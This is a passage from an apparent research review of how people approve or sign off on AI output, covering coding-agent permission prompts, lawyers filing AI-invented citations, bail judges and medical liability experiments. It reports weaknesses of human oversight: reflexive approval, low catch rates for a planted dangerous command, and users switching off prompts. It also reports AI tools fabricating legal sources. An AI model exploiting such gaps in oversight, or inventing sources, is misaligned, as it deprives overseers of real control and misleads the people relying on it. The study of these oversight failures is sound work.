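The second half of that conclusion relies on participants' self-reports. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found them clear or held the AI responsible. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible, which could easily be chance in a group of this size. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the tasks, so those who had just changed an answer on the AI's advice had a fair reason to say that the AI contributed to it. The experiment makes the shift in responsibility plausible but doesn't show that explanations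 cause it.

Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards that they did not test. One is a reminder such as "Final decision authority remains with you". The hiring experiment gives little reason to expect a reminder alone to help much. Another is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation. For example, an approver could write down which database she expects the command to touch, then compare that with what the agent says.

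This would at least force her to look. But if she has written "this looks harmless" for a reviewer to read, she may start defending that position, as the students in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's study did with theirs. Asking her for a fact, such as the address, would be safer than asking for an opinion.

### From gauges to commands

Checking was easy in the flight simulations because the gauges were on the same screen as the aid, and participants knew the gauges were always right. An approver may have to find the agent's configuration file, understand it, and work out whether the address in it belongs to the live site. As in the earlier example, she won't run a check that is more trouble than the blame it would spare her, even if she is certain there will be an audit.

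Time pressure can have the same effect. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots. Its displays were confusing, and its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. The prospect of an interview probably would not have helped them use that time better.

The experimenters also had no stake in whether participants followed the aid, unlike an employer who has paid for an agent. The 2000 experiment shows that people can become more careful without rejecting good advice when their audience wants only accuracy. It did not test how they would behave if they answered to an employer with a stake in the agent's use.

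Participants in these experiments also could not do irreversible harm. People held accountable for approving dangerous commands might become too cautious, as people did in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment. That would look like an improvement in a study that counts only how often people follow wrong advice.

Finally, each experiment was brief. Wilkins points out that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, and the experimenters never had to sustain them. Kupfer and colleagues told participants that they would have to justify their choices, then explained afterward that they would not. An employer can do that only once, because an approver who goes six months without being asked about her decisions will probably conclude that nobody is going to ask.

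## What people who approve or sign for AI output do at work

Unlike laboratory sessions, workplace records cover months or years of ordinary decisions. But employers and courts rarely change one thing at a time, so the records show what people did more clearly than why.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users approve the single-action prompts by reflex. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported an approval rate of 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

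Anthropic released the newer figures to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of human approval. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

We can learn little about scrutiny from the 97% approval rate, because most prompts are probably harmless. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a flawless approver would approve 99.5% of prompts, which is more than real users do. Many of the commands that users refused may have been safe ones they wanted done differently. The rise from 93% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, perhaps because users grew careless or because a better agent gave them fewer reasons to refuse.

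Users can also stop the agent from asking for approval. In June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all prompts. The 97% covers only the prompts that remain. An employer who starts asking approvers to explain their decisions would also have to control these settings, because turning off the prompts is the easiest way to avoid having to explain an approval.

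The 39% suggests that people do push back when the question is worth reading. A plan describes choices that the user probably has opinions about, and rejecting it is easy because no work has started and there is nothing to undo. But someone who rejects a plan because she prefers a different design may not have checked it for anything dangerous.

Two very different explanations could account for the gap between plans and single actions. Users may be rejecting the bad plans, in which case the steps that follow should mostly be sound and approving nearly all of them is reasonable. Or users may feel committed once they have accepted a plan, as the students in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment did once they had rated a policy, and so approve steps they would otherwise have questioned. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people catch the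 same bad command with and without a plan they have already accepted.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic also paid for a study of how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

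Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but the testers may also have learned that dangerous commands are rare. If someone starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and then sees 50 harmless ones in a row, the chance that the next is dangerous is 1 in 52, or about 2%, under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases. A break helps with fatigue, but an approver who has correctly learned that almost every command is harmless will still expect the next one to be harmless afterward.

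The testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody's vigilance was measured twice, and those who got through 50 prompts before the switch may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

The fall also doesn't prove that testers became worse at telling bad commands from good ones, because Anthropic doesn't give their false refusal rate. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later. Then d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, would be about 0.93 at both points. The testers would have become more willing to approve commands without losing any skill, though the database would be no safer than if their skill had declined.

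The study can't show the effect of accountability because the researchers didn't vary it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they could reasonably have assumed it was their coding. They had no project of their own at risk, and no colleague would ask them about the command the next day. In the flight simulations, accountability reduced errors only when people answered for accuracy or for their overall performance, so being evaluated on something else may have done little to improve the testers' scrutiny. People approving changes to their own company's database might do better. But even if accountability had doubled the testers' catch rate, they would still have approved almost three in four of the dangerous commands.

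Workload limits how carefully anyone can review AI output. Anthropic estimates that developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept output routinely, and that this can be a rational response to the job. If so, an employer who adds accountability without reducing the number of prompts will mainly get explanations of why reviewers lacked the time to check.

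### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

Few people are held accountable for checking their work as formally as lawyers are. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its accuracy, however she produced it. She knows this before she signs, and the judge cares about accuracy, understands the material and is entitled to question her, so courts meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking. Even so, lawyers still file briefs that cite cases an AI system invented.

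The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counted 16 judges in the database by April 2026.

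The usual penalty is modest. Only 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers led to a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases, and many of the other entries record a warning or an order to explain. Some penalties are much more severe. Vaquill found one case that cost $110,204, and Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who, besides ordering the payment, imposed sanctions that ended the case.

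#### What the lawyers said they had checked

When judges asked lawyers what they had checked, many admitted that they had checked very little. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes one who did not "manually verify" his quotations because he did not know that AI often makes up sources. 404 Media reports that others blamed their IT, their assistants, illness or a family emergency. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases often said they had thought the chatbot was something like Westlaw, a professional database of real cases.

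That excuse has become weaker since 2024, when bar associations began telling lawyers to learn what these tools can and can't do. But Westlaw now sells AI tools too, and a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may still trust a product with a familiar name. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from one of Westlaw's AI tools without confirming them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal search tools of this kind made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

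These explanations need some caution, because lawyers gave them after a judge had caught the error, and judges are more lenient with lawyers who are candid. In one case that Vaquill describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. It is also more comfortable to say "I didn't know" than "I knew, and I was in a hurry". A Colorado lawyer who had discovered the false citations before his hearing kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In an Oregon case, the invented cases were removed from the brief but the legal claims that had rested on them stayed in, which the court called a coverup and which looks a lot like defensive bolstering.

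#### A count without a denominator

The 587 cases don't establish that signatures and sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations have gone unnoticed. If 2026 continues at the pace of its first nine months, it will bring about 465 cases involving lawyers, roughly 2.25 times as many as 2025. If the number of AI-assisted documents lawyers filed grew by more than that, the error rate per document fell. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

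People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and they account for more of the cases than lawyers do, but this doesn't show whether accountability improves checking. They also lack legal training and access to the databases where they could check a citation, and they may file more or fewer AI-written documents than lawyers do.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI. But *Commit or Abstain?* reports tests of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. However, many lawyers have moved on to newer models and to tools that search real cases.

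Tougher penalties might also have contributed to the fall. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), courts imposed harsher sanctions after finding that lighter ones had not deterred people. But the fall is recent, and better tools, tougher judges and wider publicity all came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Fines alone would be a weak reason to check. If a brief has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer values her time at $300 an hour, checking them all costs her $750. If the fine is $3,000, that is worthwhile only when the unchecked brief has more than a one in four chance of being fined. Most lawyers who check are presumably protecting their clients, reputations and licences, or trying to do the job properly. An approver has no licence to lose, so a small penalty would give her even less reason to check.

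When several people sign, courts must also divide responsibility among them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility but had received the filing at the last minute. Sparing him seems humane, but if lateness excuses a signature, a second person approving an AI's command has less reason to insist on seeing it early enough to check it.

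Some rule makers now want to make the signature more specific. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Under an equivalent rule, an approver who today just clicks "approve" would have to confirm the address of the database, which would at least tell her what to look at. But a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can also sign a longer statement without reading it. Lawyers already had a duty to get their filings right, and Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that the problem had persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training.

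### Putting the audit partner's name on the report

Company audits allow a better comparison because regulators began requiring personal signatures on a known date. Until 2009, a British audit report could be signed in the accounting firm's name alone. Since then, the partner who led the audit has had to sign it personally. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after the change.

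Afterward, companies' profits included smaller abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that ordinary business doesn't explain and that managers can use to flatter results. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state an objection to the accounts, and charged higher fees.

Auditors withhold full approval by issuing a qualified report, so more of these reports could mean either that auditors checked better or that they objected more to protect themselves. The smaller accruals make better checking more likely. The higher fees are consistent with partners doing more work, though firms may also have charged for the extra risk. The main rival explanation is the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful in the same years.

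American regulators chose a weaker version. Since 2017, firms have named the lead partner in a separate public form, which the partner doesn't sign. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in affected audits with the change in comparison groups and found no clear effect on audit quality or fees.

Perhaps a signature makes people feel responsible in a way that an entry on a form does not. Or American partners may already have feared inspections and lawsuits so much that one more form made no difference. Either way, an employer probably won't get much more scrutiny by adding the approver's name to a log.

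### Judges who had a recommendation behind them

An approver may also be more willing to say yes if someone else will share the blame. In Kentucky, a judge decides by phone within about a day of an arrest whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. The decision takes a few minutes. A court officer can tell the judge whether the defendant scored as low, moderate or high risk on a checklist. In June 2011, a new law kept these ratings but added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants rated low or moderate risk.

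In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that allowed the economist Alex Albright (2025) to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. She studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist did not change. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

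She also looked at defendants close to the cutoff, who should be most alike. A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cutoff than just above it. But a gap of 6.5 points already existed before the law, because the risk label changed at the cutoff and more people above it had felony records. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

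The law also required judges to hear the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and correcting for the remaining cases lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so an increase of that size means the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

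Her most telling comparison involves defendants facing minor charges who scored zero. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, yet leniency towards them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that judges are more easily blamed for leniency. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a jailed person would have behaved well outside. After 2011, a judge could point to the legislature. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the lawmakers who recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this kind of shift.

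Motives other than avoiding blame would produce the same numbers. The legislature had told judges what it wanted, so they may simply have given the answer it favoured. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation had to state a reason, and although "flight risk" was enough, agreeing was still easier in a call that lasted a few minutes. Judges may also have come to believe that jailing people over money was worse than they had thought. The data count against the idea that recommendations only convey information about risk, but they don't show that avoiding blame was the motive. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Albright is more careful, writing only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

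Rising workload or fatigue is a less likely explanation, since it should also have affected decisions about high-risk defendants, which hardly changed. But the law made many other changes at once, including a requirement that police issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences. Albright removed those offences from her data. She also had less than three months of cases from before the law, so the earlier gap at the cutoff is uncertain.

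It is also unclear how much the decisions mattered in practice. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Perhaps many people who no longer had to pay would have managed to pay anyway.

In this case, protection from blame made people approve more often, when fear of visible mistakes had probably made them refuse too often. For an approver who already accepts almost everything, a firm could instead protect refusals, with a written rule that approvers should refuse any command that does not show which database it will change. She would then be following the rule when she refused, and an impatient manager would have to argue with whoever wrote it.

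*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied how bail judges behaved when competitive partisan elections made them more accountable. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the vote, they returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

The judges seem to have chosen what would be easiest to defend to voters, without much benefit to public safety. But voters are unlike a good reviewer, because they mostly notice one kind of mistake and don't ask a judge how she reached her decision. An employer who checks decisions only after a disaster would be similar.

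### Umpires who could be overruled in public

Professional tennis shows what people do when a machine checks them afterwards. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a big screen then showed where a camera system called Hawk-Eye had tracked the ball landing. If the officials were wrong, the system overruled them in front of the crowd. Players had limited challenges but rarely ran out, so officials almost always knew a mistake might be exposed.

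*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' first calls with where the ball landed, both with and without the threat of review. It uses 109 men's singles matches from before players could challenge calls and 589 from after. Hawk-Eye was already recording matches at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, which gave the study a record of the right answers that few workplaces can match.

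Review changed the closest calls most, making officials more likely to say "in". When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without review, and review raised that rate by 8.6 percentage points. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, review lowered the rate of wrong "out" calls by 4.1 points.

| Errors per 100 close calls | No review | First calls under review | After Hawk-Eye's corrections |
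|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Both | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

*Balls landing within 100 mm of a line, from Almog and colleagues, without adjustment for differences between matches.*

Calling a ball in lets play continue, much as approving a command lets work continue. Calling it out stops the rally. If an "out" call is wrong, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. A wrong "in" call is easier to fix because the correction usually settles who won the point. Almog and colleagues think that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because they are harder to fix.

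Under Hawk-Eye review, officials shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, even though that mistake was more likely to be corrected on the big screen. Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of the balls wrongly called in and 22% of those wrongly called out. This suggests that officials weren't simply trying to avoid being overruled, and that what happened after a correction mattered more to them than the correction itself.

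The officials' behaviour within matches fits this account. After a public reversal, they tended to avoid the type of mistake they had just made, and this shift was larger after they had wrongly stopped play. The shifts associated with one more reversal of each kind differed by 8.9 percentage points. This evidence is only suggestive, because players choose when to challenge.

#### Did review make the officials more careful?

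Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that reviewers relax when they know a machine will catch their errors. After adjustment, the rate of wrong first calls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect of review depended on how close the ball landed to the line. For balls that landed between 20 and 100 mm from it, officials' error rate under review was lower by 1.7 points on serves and 2.0 points during rallies. For serves within 20 mm, the hardest calls, it was 7.3 points higher. A natural reading is that the threat of review made officials pay more attention, which helped when they could see the answer but only changed their guesses when they couldn't. An approver who can find the address of a live database on her screen is more like an official judging the easier balls. If the address is in a file she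 can't interpret, extra pressure may change only which way she guesses.

Almog and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. Officials may have learned from Hawk-Eye how close balls land, felt embarrassed, or picked up an unwritten expectation from their superiors. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and assessment had not changed much. Fatigue doesn't easily explain the shift either, because the analysis accounts for how far into the match each call came.

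A bigger problem is that the tournaments with review were mostly different events from those without it, and took place later. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers also can't tell whether officials would have responded the same way to a human reviewer.

Fewer mistakes don't always mean less damage. The researchers calculated that the change in officials' first calls made review more valuable if both kinds of uncorrected error were equally harmful, but less valuable if wrongly calling a ball in did more than about four times as much harm as wrongly calling it out. With databases, the difference in harm between the two kinds of error could easily be larger than that, so an employer needs to know which kind its approvers are shifting towards as well as how many errors they make.

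Whether an approver leans towards approving or refusing probably depends on what happens to her after someone reverses her decision. If a needless refusal leads to an argument with the release manager, while a second check quietly blocks her bad approvals, she has a reason to approve when unsure, just as the umpires had a reason to let play continue.

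## Who gets blamed for following or overruling an AI

An approver who is unsure about the database command has to guess which mistake people would blame her for more. In the earlier worked example, her choice depended on how the blame for a bad approval (b1) compared with the blame for a needless refusal (b2), but both values were assumptions. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of blame, mostly by asking members of the public to judge a doctor who followed or overruled an AI system before a patient was harmed.

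### Doctors and an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports such an experiment, run in March 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the doctor has less risk of losing a lawsuit.

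For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with members of the American and German public and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
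|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*Average ratings of how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.*

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. Rejecting unusual advice didn't clearly raise the doctor's rating in any group, even though it meant giving the patient the standard dose.

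In the 2020 ratings, the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when it had not. The unusual dose scored 5.09 with the AI's recommendation and 3.87 without it. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Legal scholars had expected the standard dose to matter more, because malpractice law has traditionally protected doctors who do what other doctors do.

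The same calculation for the American public in 2023 gives 0.42 for the AI's agreement and 0.29 for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues count this as a successful replication because the pattern is the same, but the AI protected the doctor only about a third as much as in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI. The two studies also recruited participants through different companies and excluded many of them, about a third in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans in 2023.

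Hindsight may explain part of the result. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors who accepted the advice had followed an AI that turned out to be wrong, while those who rejected it had overruled one that turned out to be right. Participants may have judged the second group harshly because the AI had given them the right answer.

If people judge approvers in the same way, an approver is safest from blame when she approves a routine-looking action that the agent recommends. The command to compare two database layouts looked routine and the agent recommended it, but it would have emptied the live database.

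### Radiologists who missed a brain bleed

Following an AI gave radiologists little protection from blame in an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

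Agreeing with a mistaken AI therefore helped the radiologist's defence only slightly, while disagreeing with a correct one hurt it a lot. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly in both cases when they were told about the AI's errors. Where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. Perhaps they took the error rate as a sign that bleeds are hard to spot, though they could instead have concluded that a radiologist with such a fallible assistant should have looked harder.

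An approver may work with both a coding agent that recommends approval and a separate safety tool that flags dangerous commands. If she approves a command that deletes the database, she can expect little protection from having agreed with the mistaken agent. But if the safety tool had flagged the command, she would be in the position of the radiologist who overruled a correct warning. She therefore has a strong reason to refuse everything the tool flags, including false alarms.

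Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, similarly says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and extra tests. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every patient with a missed bleed sues, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient is the chance of losing, and a radiologist will accept a 1% risk of losing a lawsuit. Without AI, he can send a patient home if the chance of a bleed is below about 1.8% (0.01/0.56). If the AI has flagged the scan, the limit drops to about 1.3% (0.01/0.75). If the radiologist puts a patient's chance of a bleed at 1.5% after taking the AI's warning into account, the patient would get another test only because of the AI's effect on the jury.

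In a 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists reported concern about their legal position when they overrode the AI. This worry may fade with use. British radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overruling it.

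Bernstein's team then tested whether radiologists could reduce their malpractice risk by changing when they read a scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The share siding with the patient was 74.7% when he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when he read it both before and after.

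The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Similarly, an approver who records her own expectation before she reads the agent's reason might get less blame without making a better decision. AJMC (2026), a news outlet covering the study, adds that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses the problem, which is the situation an approver faces when her agent has the wrong address.

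### Watching someone else use a machine

Jurors judge a stranger from a written story, but an approver's manager may have watched her work for months. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied how people judge the responsibility of someone they have watched. They put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, played a factory inspector and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from an alert that turned red or green. The other student sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two alert systems, one about as accurate as the actor alone and one much more accurate.

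Douer and Meyer measure a person's responsibility as

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's decision and Y is the alert. H(X) is the entropy of the decisions, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable they remain to someone who has seen the alert. The result is 0 for a person who always does what the alert indicates and 1 for a person whose decisions have nothing to do with it. Actors who used the alerts as well as possible would have scored 69% with the weaker system and 12% with the better one. They actually scored 81% and 49%, because they trusted their own judgement too much.

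Both students then rated the actor's responsibility from 1 to 7.

| Who gave the rating | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers saw less difference between the two systems than actors did. Both groups rated which system the actor had relied on more, on a scale where 4 means no difference and 7 means the better system by far. Actors gave an average rating of 6.2, and observers gave 5.0. Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may pay too little attention to how good a system is, and so blame people who were right to trust it. They also cite their earlier study of a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

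The experiment only partly supports this. Actors and observers did not differ overall, and with the weaker system observers held the actors slightly less responsible than the actors held themselves. The observers' higher rating for the better system wasn't obviously a mistake, because the actors still relied on their own judgement about four times as much as they should have.

The formula also doesn't work for approvers. A coding agent recommends approval every time, so its recommendation can't be used to predict when an approver will refuse. An approver who refused any commands would score 100%, even if she chose them at random. If she approved everything, the measure would be undefined.

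### The moral crumple zone

These managers might turn an operator into what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, and argued that people may assign responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

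The medical experiments can't test this idea properly. The doctors in them could choose another dose or look at the scan again, so blaming them may have been fair. The experiments also didn't have people divide blame between the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the AI.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and whether the driver would have been aware of the situation and able to take control. They blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

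Putting a person in charge of an AI also seems to shift blame towards that person. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They considered everyone else connected with the system less responsible and less deserving of punishment when the AI was supervised. A company that adds an approver might therefore be blamed less for its agent's mistakes, even if the approver catches none of them.

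*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants considered a story in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly, and nothing showed which member was at fault. They held a human member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human.

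Nyilasy and colleagues found that people rate themselves as more responsible when they work with an AI partner than with a human one. They think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. They did not register their plans in advance, but the result went the same way in all four studies. The difference was modest, with ratings in the first study of 48 out of 100 with an AI and 41 with a human.

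Other experiments found that AI can take some of the blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people and found that blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* describes a study in which people divided responsibility between a driver and an AI assistant, but not between a driver and an ordinary tool.

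Calling an AI an employee may also shift blame from people to the AI. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers by the consultancy BCG. When the study described the AI as an employee, managers held individuals 9 percentage points less accountable for errors and the AI 8 points more accountable. They also found 18% fewer errors.

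The experiments support a weaker version of Elish's idea. People blame a human overseer for things she could hardly have prevented, but they also blame machines, and blame them more when they have clearly broken a rule. An approver risks the most blame when nobody can tell what went wrong. If her screen never showed which database the command would empty, holding her accountable would give her more reason to fear blame without helping her identify the database.

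### Managers who protect themselves

Outside medicine, people often make defensive decisions without expecting a lawsuit. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They told the managers that decision makers frequently choose an option that protects themselves over the one that is best for the organisation, then asked how many of their own 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

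The average answer was 2.5, with 80% of the managers admitting to at least one such decision and 17% to five or more. Artinger and colleagues think these figures are probably low, because people tend to under-report such behaviour. Managers also passed the invitation down the hierarchy, so those who feared the answers could have kept it from their subordinates. But telling people that defensive decisions are frequent probably makes them easier to admit, and a decision with "a defensive component" may still have been reasonable. The survey is good evidence that the behaviour is common, but the estimate that it affects a quarter of important decisions is less certain.

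In 35% of the managers' examples, the manager wanted to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. Under such pressure, one manager hired an internal applicant despite being fairly confident that an external one would do better. Most managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason.

An approver is probably in a similar situation. She may worry less about a formal inquiry into a lost database than about telling the manager with the Friday deadline that his release will be late. In the worked example, that conversation is part of b2, although it wouldn't appear in any written policy.

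Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams looked for the causes of failures rather than for someone to blame. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and both answers came from the same questionnaire, so managers who disliked their jobs may have answered every question more negatively. The result still suggests that an employer should look at how a team treats mistakes before making its members more accountable for them.

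### Explaining a decision, or avoiding its explanation

Employers can also hold people accountable for decisions they have no power to change. In *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), researchers describe their own field study, which included a large German bank they followed from 2019 to 2025. The bank's AI system approved or rejected loans automatically. Loan officers could not override it but had to explain and justify its decisions to customers.

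The system gave the officers a few bullet points for each rejection, which often made little sense to them. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. The officers feared that admitting their confusion would damage their standing as experts, so they gave customers more familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these had played no part in the decision. Some customers noticed the reasons didn't fit and moved to another bank.

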